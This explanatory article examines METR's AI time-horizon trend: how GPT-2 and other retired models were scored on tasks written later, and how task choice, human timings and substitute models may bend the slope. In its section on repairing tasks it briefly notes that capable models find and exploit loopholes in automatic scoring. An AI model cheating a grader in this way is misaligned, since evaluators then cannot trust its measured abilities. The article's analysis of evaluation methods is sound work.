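# Scoring older AI models on newly built benchmarks to create long trend series

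## Why old models are run on new tests

Retrospective scoring means running an AI model on tasks written after the model came out. Evaluators do it to chart progress as one line over many years. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, published the best-known line of this kind in March 2025. The line starts with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. METR wrote the tasks used to score GPT-2 years after the model was last of practical use.

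People look at the chart mainly to see how steep the trend is. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the *New York Times* has likened the chart to Moore's law, the decades-long doubling of transistors on a chip, and that it helped set off calls for a slowdown in AI development. Forecasters extend the line to estimate when AI systems will complete tasks that take a human a month. The early points help determine the slope, and METR produced them already knowing how AI had progressed since.

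### Floors and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and it can distinguish between models only within a range of ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out that a bad model and a far worse one both score 0% on a hard test, while a very good model and a better one both score 100% on an easy test. Evaluators say that the first pair is at the floor and that the second pair has saturated the test. The floor can be above 0%, since a model that guesses on questions with four options gets about 25%. Because models improve quickly, they spend little time in the range that any one benchmark can measure.

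The way people build benchmarks further narrows the range of models a test can compare. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper behind METR's chart, Kwa, West and colleagues point out that builders often keep only the questions that the best current models get wrong. Current models therefore start near the lowest possible score, and older models probably score no higher than that minimum. Kwa and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks allow no meaningful comparison between GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025.

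Their results show the effect. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) is a set of 66 one-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. HCAST is a set of longer software tasks, 97 in the 2025 paper, that take a person between a minute and 30 hours. The figures are average success rates.

| Model | Year | SWAA | HCAST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
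| GPT-2 | 2019 | 40% | not run |
| GPT-3 (substitute version) | 2020 | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 (substitute version) | 2022 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 98% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 100% | 58% |

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are 25 points apart on SWAA, while GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are only two points apart. On HCAST, GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are 35 points apart, but GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 look the same. METR couldn't run GPT-2 on HCAST because the model can't take in enough text at once to work with METR's software. METR assigned it a zero because GPT-3, which is far more capable, had scored zero.

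METR has had to add easy tasks to measure the models of 2019 and very long ones to measure those of 2026. Hard tasks alone can fail to separate older models. On RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks of eight hours each, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus all scored zero, while OpenAI's o3 scored 40%. Newer models, in turn, need longer tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its original suite from 170 tasks (TH1) to 228 (TH1.1) and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In February a METR progress report (2026) already called the enlarged suite nearly saturated. Since May 2026 METR's live chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's next update came in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty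 and colleagues, 2026) reported on a further set of tasks (TH2). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

### Two ways to build a long series

METR retests old models on tasks that span a huge range of difficulty. It places all the tasks on a single scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. A 10-second task and a 10-hour task can share this scale because people were timed on both.

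Epoch AI uses existing scores instead of running old models on new tests. Its statistical method assumes that each model has one number for capability and each benchmark has one number for difficulty, much as chess players and chess puzzles both have ratings. It then finds the numbers that best fit all the scores together. The first version linked about 40 benchmarks and 200 models without any new test runs. The links depend on bridge models, which have scores on more than one benchmark. In the table, GPT-3.5 could serve as a bridge between SWAA and HCAST, but a poor one, because its score is close to the maximum on SWAA and almost at the minimum on HCAST.

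Epoch AI now publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Nguyen and Fithian explain that because the index is not tied to an outside quantity such as human time, it can combine many kinds of benchmark, but its units are harder to interpret. A high score, for example, does not necessarily mean that a model can do office work as well as an employee should. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

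Hindsight can influence how people write the tasks for METR's series and set up the old models to attempt them, and which benchmarks and models they include in Epoch AI's.

### What a time horizon measures

METR measures each model by its 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model is predicted to complete successfully half the time. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2 at 2 seconds and o3 at 110 minutes. For comparison, a person takes about a minute to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia, 56 minutes to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and eight hours to speed up a financial testing program with custom graphics-chip code.

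The name misleads many readers. When AI agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. It also does not mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

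Human task times come from baselines, which are timed attempts by people with the relevant skills. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours, and measured task length from the successful attempts only. They estimated the length of tasks that had no usable baseline. The longest tasks depend most on estimates. In TH1.1, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times.

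A model by itself produces only text. A scaffold is the software around it that runs the commands it writes, returns the results and lets it take many steps. Elicitation is the wider job of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools and tuning. METR does this on a small development set of tasks, then runs the model on a separate, larger test set. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while every other model got the same scaffolds with minor changes at most. Uneven effort distorts a trend if it correlates with release date, and both of those models date from 2024.

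### Why METR wanted the early years

In exploratory work before it tested GPT-2, METR measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on HCAST and RE-Bench alone, and found that horizons doubled about every six months. The error bars were very wide because the release dates spanned only two years and the horizons only about five doublings. Only two of the nine models, both versions of GPT-4, came from 2023, and leaving them out cut the doubling time to about three months. Kwa and colleagues judged that no extrapolation from these data would be robust.

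Running old models on a new benchmark extends the trend backwards, without the wait for new models. "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" took this approach. The shortest HCAST tasks take people about a minute, which is too long for any model before GPT-4, so the paper added SWAA, a set of short software tasks, the shortest of which takes under 2 seconds. This put GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the trend, which then covered six years. Over that period, the length of tasks that models could complete doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Without SWAA, and with only models from 2023 onwards, the doubling time was 172 days, a difference within the margin of error.

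That is a large gain in precision from 66 small tasks. It also means that the entire record before 2023 consists of three models, all measured retrospectively.

### Slope and level

A measurement error can shift the whole trend line up or down (a level error) or change its steepness (a slope error). Suppose METR's baseliners were slow and every task should count as half as long. Every horizon would then halve, and on the chart's logarithmic axis the line would drop but keep its steepness. If the mistake affected only the short tasks, the old models' horizons would change while the new models' stayed the same, and the line would tilt.

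Forecasts are less sensitive to an error in a model's time horizon than to an error in the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues give the example of o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is eight doublings away, or about 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later. If the true doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

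"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" explains why its trend's slope is more trustworthy than any single horizon. Tasks that take humans the same time vary a lot in how hard they are for AI, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's measured horizon together, and the error cancels out of the trend. This is a good argument for models that attempted the same tasks, but it is much weaker for the two ends of the line. The published success rates include no HCAST figure for GPT-2 and no SWAA figure for o3, so luck in the choice of short tasks could move one end without affecting the other.

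The time horizon rises from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes six years later, which is nearly twelve doublings. If GPT-2's horizon had been 8 seconds, there would be two fewer doublings, and the doubling time calculated from those two points alone would be about a fifth longer. A trend line fitted to all the models would change less.

Tilts of this size have occurred. When METR moved to TH1.1, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributed this to new tasks with a slightly different spread of difficulty, added without rigid selection criteria. A March 2026 correction to the curve-fitting, described in a note on modelling assumptions (METR 2026), cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, which tilts the line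 the other way.

More reassuringly, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that carrying the uncertainty in human task times through the whole calculation changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the spread between people, however, would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The check could not test whether METR's stronger baseliners did the harder tasks. If they did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, recent models would get too little credit, and the true slope would be steeper than the published one.

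When people score old models retrospectively, they make choices with knowledge of later progress, and those choices may change the slope of the trend as well as its level. The slope could change in either direction. A task author used to modern chat models may write questions in a form that GPT-2 handles badly, which would steepen the trend. An engineer who knows prompting techniques unknown in 2019 may get higher scores from GPT-2 than its first users did, which would flatten it.

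### Hindsight in the data and hindsight in the forecast

Researchers also have to choose a curve to fit through the points, usually after looking at them. This choice also involves hindsight, but it is a separate problem with its own remedies. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates are used only to plot the horizons, not to estimate them. The choice of curve therefore has no effect on GPT-2's estimated horizon of 2 seconds and can't correct it if the tasks were wrong.

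Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential because it fitted their 12 frontier models very well, while straight-line and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly. They rejected more flexible curves as likely to overfit so few points. The choice of years matters at least as much. Extrapolating from their full record gives a one-month horizon in about mid-2029, while using only the 2024–2025 models gives around 2027. METR's data are public, so anyone who disagrees with these choices can fit another curve. Resolving doubts about the tasks takes more work, because it requires new tasks, new baselines and old models that still run.

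A forecaster can test a method on the past by fitting a curve to the points up to 2022 and checking it against later results. That can be a fair test of the curve, but nobody could have drawn the curve in 2022, because the time horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did not exist until METR wrote SWAA, after it had already measured GPT-4 and its successors.

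## Choosing and building tasks after the fact

To put GPT-2 and o3 on one scale, METR had to pick a field of work, set the range of task lengths, word the tasks, throw out the bad ones and time people on the rest. It made these choices knowing roughly what each model could do. A choice that raises or lowers every time horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope of the trend, but one that affects the three oldest models differently from the others could distort it.

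### The field

Nearly all of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. David Rein, who managed the development of HCAST, explained this choice in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026). He said that METR worries most about AI systems that could speed up AI research, and that a program can check whether code works but not whether a short story is good. He also said that AI developers concentrate on this kind of work, but he thought this was the sketchiest reason and accepted that a test built on it overestimates what models can do elsewhere.

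It is also the reason that depends on hindsight. GPT-2 just continued the text it was given, and the push to make models good at programming came later. If models have improved faster at software than at most other work, a suite of software tasks gives a steeper trend line than a suite drawn from work in general. METR's knowledge of current models also shaped the tasks in a smaller way. Kwa and colleagues explain that most HCAST tasks need no images because modern systems handle text better. In a list of the method's limitations, METR (2026) puts horizons for visual computer tasks at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Such a gap affects the slope only if it has widened over the years.

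Developers now train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, and METR points out that any automatically scored test task could also be used for training. A test made of such tasks will tend to overstate the abilities of models trained this way unless its tasks are more realistic than the developers' own, which is hard to achieve. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had no such training, so any inflation affects the scores of recent models and makes the trend steeper.

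This weakens the common reading of the chart as a picture of AI progress in general, but it doesn't weaken a claim about well-specified software tasks.

### The range of difficulty

METR's 2025 suite has 170 tasks from three sources, which differ in much more than length.

| | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 66, in 5 families | 97, in 46 families | 7 |
| Human time | 1 to 30 seconds | 1 minute to 30 hours | 8 hours, fixed |
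| People timed | METR employees | Outside contractors | Outside contractors |
| What the model gets | One question | A computer and many steps | A computer and many steps |

METR groups similar tasks, such as making crosswords of different sizes, into families. It gives each task in a large family less weight so that a single type of task can't dominate the result.

The suite has few tasks that take between 15 seconds and four minutes. METR wrote SWAA to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3, so it aimed for tasks of 2 to 15 seconds, while most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. GPT-3.5 gets nearly everything right on SWAA and nearly everything wrong on HCAST, so its horizon falls somewhere in that gap, and the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure little in this range. Their plot of success against task length also shows a jump at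 about one minute, where the tasks change from SWAA to HCAST.

Longer tasks are also scarce. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range where the leading models of 2025 had their time horizons. The topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could train models on similar material, perhaps unintentionally. That would raise the newest points on the trend without changing the others.

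### Writing SWAA

METR based the SWAA questions on the many small steps in software work that take a person a few seconds. Three of the five families are multiple choice. In these, the model picks which file has a certain property, which team at a company should look into an alert, or what to do with an incoming request. In the other two, it fills in a blank with either one missing word of code or the answer to a simple sum. In one file question, the model picks which of four files most likely holds a password, and the choices include a text file called "credentials" and a set of installation notes.

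Kwa and colleagues took three precautions against designing the test to fit the result. The task authors finished all 71 drafts before anyone ran a model on them. METR developed the prompt, which includes a few solved examples, on a separate set of tasks. It also cut the 71 drafts to 66 by dropping those that more than one of the people timed had failed, so model scores did not affect which tasks were kept.

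These precautions rule out the crudest form of hindsight, in which authors look at GPT-2's answers and adjust the questions until its score falls on the trend line.

But the authors were blind only to scores on these tasks. They knew which models SWAA was for, and METR already had a trend for recent models. Rein told Filan that the first version of the graph, from December 2024, used only that year's models, and that the team then asked whether the trend extended backwards. In METR's exploratory data, horizons doubled about every six months. Extrapolating back at that rate from GPT-4's horizon of about five minutes gives GPT-2 a horizon of about one second. Anyone on the project could therefore have worked out roughly what the trend predicted for GPT-2.

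There is no sign that anyone wrote questions to hit that number, and task writers can't control how long a given task takes a person. They do decide which two-second tasks to write. A person may need the same time to complete a common line of code as to do some arithmetic, but completing the code is close to what GPT-2 learned to do in training, while it does arithmetic badly. GPT-2's score of 40% therefore depends heavily on the mix of the five families. METR could have chosen a different mix in good faith and got a different horizon.

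Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote many of the SWAA tasks. This can't have mattered much for recent models, which get almost everything right, but it could have raised or lowered the scores of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Phrasing that suits a chat assistant may lower the older models' scores and steepen the trend line. Model-written questions can also be formulaic, with one obviously fitting answer, which would help a text predictor and flatten the trend line. METR could test this by having people write a second set of questions to the same specification and running GPT-2 on both sets.

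METR concedes that SWAA is of lower quality than some easy benchmarks outside software, such as GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. But it argues that the slope is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds, as long as the test used to measure it isn't badly biased. The blinding is the best evidence against such bias.

METR could also have used existing questions. LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, dates from 2016, so nobody could have written it with GPT-2's results in mind. Kwa and colleagues left out LAMBADA and GSM8K because the skills they test don't apply directly to software work. That is a fair reason, but it meant giving up questions written without hindsight for ones closer to software work.

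Wording can matter on the longer tasks too. In one HCAST task, the model has to search a set of folders for a fact from "the AR report". Kwa and colleagues made a messier version by scrambling the file and folder names and removing the report's name from the prompt. People took 53 minutes on this version, up from 24, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded in 50% of its attempts, up from 34%. The report was actually called "ARA report", so on the original version o1 had often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing and guessed. Without the phrase in the prompt, it searched more widely.

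### Single questions and agent work

Recent models attempt HCAST tasks as agents, using a scaffold to take many steps. GPT-2 can't do this (Rein told Filan that it "totally flops" in the agent loop), so METR had to use a different method for it. METR gives SWAA's questions to every model in the same simple way, which makes comparisons within SWAA fair. Comparisons are less fair when a trend line combines horizons measured on single questions with horizons measured on long tasks.

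In a single multiple-choice question, someone has already found the four files, decided that the choice between them matters and listed them as options, so the model can get the answer right by luck. An agent has to do all of that work itself and also write its commands in the right format. Kwa and colleagues report that GPT-3 kept getting the format for calling a tool wrong, even after a reminder that showed the correct one. GPT-3's score of zero on HCAST and the jump in success rates at one minute therefore reflect the format of the tasks as well as their length.

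This probably flattens the long-run trend line, because GPT-2 gets credit for two-second steps that it could not have used in any real work. If METR had required agent work throughout, GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have had no measurable horizon, and the series would have started in 2022 or 2023.

### Timing people

METR timed its own employees on SWAA with a custom web app, because its usual set-up adds several seconds to each timing, sometimes tens of seconds, which is longer than a two-second task itself. The clock started after the person read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. METR collected four timings for each multiple-choice question and three for each fill-in question.

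For HCAST, METR hired outside contractors, who worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents and had little context for the tasks. METR staff later watched recordings of 50 attempts. They found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. People also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. The times measured for SWAA exclude nearly all of this reading and recall.

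To see how much context matters, Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the code's maintainers on five real issues from one of METR's own repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Three fixes that each took a maintainer 5 minutes took contractors 69, 81 and 93 minutes. Another fix took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed more work.

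METR's employees on SWAA resemble the maintainers in this comparison, and the people timed on HCAST are contractors. Suppose, then, that the SWAA times are right and that every longer task should count as several times shorter. The recent horizons fall, GPT-2's stays where it is and the line tilts. If there are D doublings between the two ends of the series and the longer tasks shrink by a factor k, the doubling time grows by a factor of

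D / (D − log₂ k)

The time horizon doubled 11.7 times in the 6.2 years between GPT-2 (2 seconds) and o3 (110 minutes), or once every 193 days. With k = 5, o3's horizon drops to 22 minutes, which leaves 9.4 doublings of about 240 days each. With k = 18, it drops to about 6 minutes and the doubling time rises to about 300 days. The correction therefore lengthens the doubling time by a quarter to a half. A line fitted to all 12 frontier models would flatten more than this, because nine points would drop together while the three oldest stayed roughly in place. The slope since 2023 would hardly change, because the nine models from that period all depend on the longer tasks.

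Timing everyone the way the contractors were timed would also make the trend line less steep. If this added ten seconds of overhead, a 2-second SWAA task would become a 12-second one. With GPT-2's horizon at 12 seconds, the doubling time between the two ends of the line would again be close to 250 days.

The correction for the longer tasks should probably be much smaller than fivefold. METR designed HCAST tasks to need little context, whereas fixing a bug in an unfamiliar repository needs a lot. In the repository figures, unfamiliarity also looks more like a fixed delay than a multiple, since the contractor needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than the maintainer in all four cases. Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes with estimates of how long each would take an engineer who knows the code. Fixes estimated at under 15 minutes took METR's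 contractors about 33 minutes on average. Two tasks estimated at between one and four hours took them between two and three hours, in line with the estimate.

The fixed time spent reading and submitting makes up a larger share of short tasks. If it makes up half of a five-minute HCAST task, GPT-4's horizon should be about half as long, while o3's should barely change, which adds a doubling between the two models. Correcting for this could therefore make the trend flatter between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and steeper since 2023, so progress would seem to have sped up more than it does on METR's chart.

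A strong advantage of contractor times is that they predict what AI agents can do. One of the five-minute fixes involved writing simple comments in ten files, and it took the contractor 93 minutes. The three models METR tried never completed it in about 30 attempts, which is hard to explain for a five-minute task but expected for a 93-minute one.

Two further errors bias the ratings of the longest tasks in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The first is that METR bases its ratings only on successful attempts. This hardly matters on SWAA, where people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, but on the longer tasks they succeeded in only 286 of 558. The ratings leave out slow people who give up, so Kwa and colleagues expect that the longest tasks may be longer than they assumed and that models may be improving faster. The second error comes from noise in the ratings. METR's *Impact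 of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. With that much noise, the tasks with the longest ratings will tend to be ones whose ratings are too high. Capping every task at eight hours lowers recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

### Four kinds of hindsight selection

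Some choices draw directly on knowledge of how AI has developed. They don't all push the same way.

| Choice | Effect on the slope |
| --- | --- |
| Picking a field where AI later advanced quickly | Steeper than for work in general |
| Picking tasks that defeat current models | Flatter up to the date of writing, steeper after it |
| Fixing or dropping tasks that newer models show to be faulty | Steeper if the fault blocked good answers, flatter if it allowed cheating |
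| Counting only the models that turned out to be the best | Steeper |

METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. If an author in 2024 writes a batch of two-hour tasks and keeps only those that the best model fails, that model will look worse at two-hour tasks than it is. GPT-3's score won't change, since it would have failed all of them anyway, so the trend up to 2024 will look flatter. The next model's score will then jump, partly because that model lacks the particular weaknesses the author selected for. Choosing tasks that models seem likely to manage within two years also excludes those they couldn't do for ten, which makes progress after 2024 look faster still.

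METR tries to make its tasks equally fair to people and models, and Kwa and colleagues stress that they did not design HCAST to be as hard as possible. They acknowledge the same bias in their ratings of task "messiness", meaning features of real work that benchmarks usually lack. They chose those features partly because models at the time seemed to struggle with them, so they expect corrections based on messiness to work less well for models released much earlier or later.

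The effect of repairing tasks is harder to judge, because repairs can favor either newer or older models. When a strong model fails an easy task, someone investigates and may find a broken scoring program, but nobody investigates when GPT-3 fails the same task because they expect it to. Repairs prompted by surprising failures therefore raise the scores of newer models and do little for older ones. Closing loopholes in the scoring instead lowers the scores of newer models, because it takes a capable model to find a loophole.

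METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53 others, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could easily cheat. It doesn't give the number of tasks with each problem, so readers can't tell whether the changes raised or lowered scores overall. METR could find out by rescoring the same models on the old and new versions of the changed tasks alone. METR also says that it sometimes has to fix tasks while a new model's runs are under way, which ties the timing of repairs even more closely to the newest models.

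METR's choice of models also tends to make the line steeper. Rein told Filan that the trend uses only the best model at any given time. For recent years METR has many candidates, and each horizon could be off by about a factor of two either way, so a model sometimes takes the lead through luck. For the years before 2023 it has just GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, all from OpenAI. If another laboratory had a better model in 2020 or 2021, the early part of the line is too low. The starting point is also arbitrary. Rein would bet that BERT, a Google model from 2018, could also pick out the password file, but METR never tested anything older than GPT-2.

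### "Against the METR graph"

Witkin makes the most sweeping criticism of METR's suite in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the problems with tasks and timings are too serious for the chart to support any meaningful conclusion. METR had not commented by the time the article appeared, but it answers many of the points in its own documents.

Witkin bases the complaint about realism on limitations that METR acknowledges. The tasks are scored automatically and involve no other people or agents. They rarely penalize a single mistake or limit resources, and their environments change little unless the model acts. When METR split its longer tasks by messiness, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* similarly objects that the tasks don't represent even everyday software work.

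This is a strong objection to using the horizons as a guide to what AI can do at work, but a weaker one to the slope of the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that on tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. Even the messier half is fairly tidy, though. No task scored above 8 on METR's 16-point messiness scale, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The comparison also can't cover the years before 2023, because the older models score almost nothing on either half.

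Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. About a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions. Of the 35 task families that Witkin could match to METR's suite, 11 had public solutions and another 10 used public problems. Memorisation would steepen the trend, since newer models could have seen more of the solutions in training. METR has since recalculated horizons without the 34 tasks in its enlarged suite that it counts as public. Most horizons changed by 5 to 10%, some up and some down.

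The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, which fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of the drop came from the RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result. METR's count of public tasks is much lower than Witkin's, perhaps because it leaves out tasks adapted from problems that were already on the web. A stricter test, which keeps only SWAA and the 32 longer tasks that are fully private, gives a doubling time of roughly eight months instead of seven, with far wider error bars.

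Witkin objects to both the sample and the pay in METR's human timing. METR recruited its contractors mainly through its employees' professional networks and ended up with about three successful timings per task. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and for being the fastest. Only one person per task could win the speed bonus, so most earned more by going slowly, which would make tasks look longer than they are. Kwa and colleagues write that the same scheme also tempted people to guess quickly, or to give up and move on to a task that promised better money. Since METR discards failed attempts, this removes slow people from the sample and makes tasks look shorter.

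METR accepts that its times are probably too long for an expert. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who knows the project. This clarifies what the times mean, but not whether they are accurate. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* also raises the concern that contractors exaggerated their times, and reruns the analysis without the tasks whose length METR had only estimated. The trend hardly changed, and still reached month-long tasks before 2030. This is reassuring about METR's estimates, but it can't show whether the measured times are inflated, because the rerun kept them.

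Many of the article's readers replied that errors in human times would shift the whole line without changing its slope. Witkin answers that the errors vary with task length. Specialists couldn't finish very short tasks much faster, but they might finish long ones much faster, and then the true slope would be shallower. Witkin is right that this could happen and that METR's confidence intervals don't cover it, since METR calculates them with the human times held fixed. METR's sensitivity analysis found that random errors in those times make little difference to the results, but an error that grows with task length would not average out.

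METR replies that its longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as its shortest, so even an error of this kind wouldn't change the doubling time much. The fivefold correction worked out above lengthens the doubling time by about a quarter, which is tolerable for the claim that horizons have grown exponentially but much less so for a forecast. METR also reports a warning from its researcher Tom Cunningham that most of the longest tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in estimating how long they take could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

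The chart gives some information about the speed of progress even if the longer tasks' rated times are far too high. If every longer task really took an eighteenth of its rated time, about the worst ratio in METR's repository test, there would still be more than seven doublings between GPT-2 and o3. Witkin therefore went too far in the comments under the article in Transformer, where a reader argued that the chart must contain some information, so ignoring it can't be right. Witkin replied that ignoring it was right, because the chart shows that AI is getting better at software, which nobody doubts, but the noise makes any lesson about speed no better than a coin flip.

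## Running and prompting retired models

By the time METR had written its short tasks, OpenAI had withdrawn the early versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, two of the three old models METR wanted to test on them. Both ran only on OpenAI's servers. The third was GPT-2, and anyone can still run the original because OpenAI published its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

### Substitutes for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

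Kwa and colleagues ran davinci-002 in place of the original GPT-3, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in place of two early versions of GPT-3.5. They plotted each result at the older model's release date. The team chose these substitutes because they were the closest models still available and because OpenAI advertised them as performing equally well.

That description is OpenAI's own, and the two substitutes are not copies of the original models. OpenAI released them in 2023, three years after GPT-3 and about a year and a half after these versions of GPT-3.5. If it trained them on newer text or by better methods, the early points are too high and the trend line is too flat. If it made them smaller to save money, they may have lost some of the originals' ability, which would make the line too steep. A line that is too flat seems more likely, since customers would notice a replacement that did worse.

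Neither error would change the trend much. In a least-squares line through the 12 frontier models, a substitute with twice the original's horizon lengthens the doubling time by about 4% for GPT-3 and by less than 2% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI published the original GPT-3's scores on dozens of benchmarks in 2020, so an evaluator could run davinci-002 on the same benchmarks to see how closely it matches. This check requires no new tasks, but it is possible only while OpenAI keeps davinci-002 running.

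AI companies also retire newer models. Before OpenAI withdrew o1-preview and a March 2023 version of GPT-4, METR used its old software to test them on the new tasks for TH1.1. It did not retest GPT-2 or the two substitutes, so the long trend still starts with their original results.

### Scores entered without a test

METR assigned GPT-2 zeros on all 104 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks because the model's limit of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) is too small for the scaffold. Kwa and colleagues report that removing the zeros has a negligible effect on their results. A model with a horizon of 2 seconds will almost certainly fail a task that takes a person several minutes, so the zeros add almost no information to the curve fit.

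The justification for the zeros is less certain than their effect. METR based them on GPT-3's score of zero, which depends partly on how strict the scaffold was. In one transcript, the scaffold required the tool's name in angle brackets before and after each command, but the model typed the name, a single bracket and then a command, such as one that creates an empty file. A less strict scaffold could have run some of these commands. GPT-3 would probably still have failed nearly everything, but a few successes on the one-minute tasks would have lengthened its time horizon.

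The published success rates have a similar gap at the other end of the record, where SWAA is blank for o3 and o4-mini. It is unclear whether METR entered perfect scores for them or fitted their curves to the longer tasks alone. A perfect score would be a safe guess, since every other model from GPT-4 onwards scored between 97% and 100%.

A safe guess can still change the result. In its note on modelling assumptions, METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. An evaluator who fills in perfect scores for easy tasks removes those failures and shortens the horizon.

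The effect should be much smaller for SWAA alone, because METR's experiment also removed failures on the shorter HCAST tasks. Even if o3's horizon fell by a quarter, the doubling time over the full record would change by only about 1%.

### Methods of the time or methods of today

Evaluators can test an old model with the methods known at its release or with those known now. A historian of technology may want the first score, which shows what people could get the model to do at the time, while a researcher who studies training may want the second. The two scores can differ widely, and they produce trends with different slopes.

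Chain-of-thought prompting shows why it matters whether older models are tested with the methods of their time or today's. The user asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, often after showing it a few worked examples. Researchers at Google described the method in January 2022, when GPT-3 was 20 months old and GPT-3.5 was two months from release. Testing each model with the methods of its time would therefore give chain-of-thought prompting to GPT-3.5 but not GPT-3, while testing with today's methods would give it to both. GPT-2 is probably too weak to benefit from it.

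Suppose, for illustration, that METR's published horizons for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 involve no written reasoning and that chain of thought would quadruple both. Prompting each model with the methods known at its release raises only GPT-3.5's horizon, and the doubling time since 2019 lengthens from 207 days to about 215. Prompting both with today's methods also raises GPT-3's horizon, and the doubling time becomes about 235 days. The models and tasks are the same in both cases, but the second trend line is flatter because GPT-3's horizon includes the gain from a technique discovered after its release.

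METR's series doesn't fit either question exactly. The SWAA prompt includes a few solved examples, a technique that became popular with GPT-3 in 2020, so GPT-2 gets some help that most of its first users didn't have. But newer models benefit more from modern methods, because METR otherwise kept that prompt simple, while its agent scaffolds let models plan in writing before each action.

For forecasting, it is better to test each older model with the methods of its own year, because a forecast for 2029 concerns what people will be able to do with the models and methods of 2029. Testing every model with today's methods leaves out past improvements in methods, which are part of the progress forecasters want to extrapolate.

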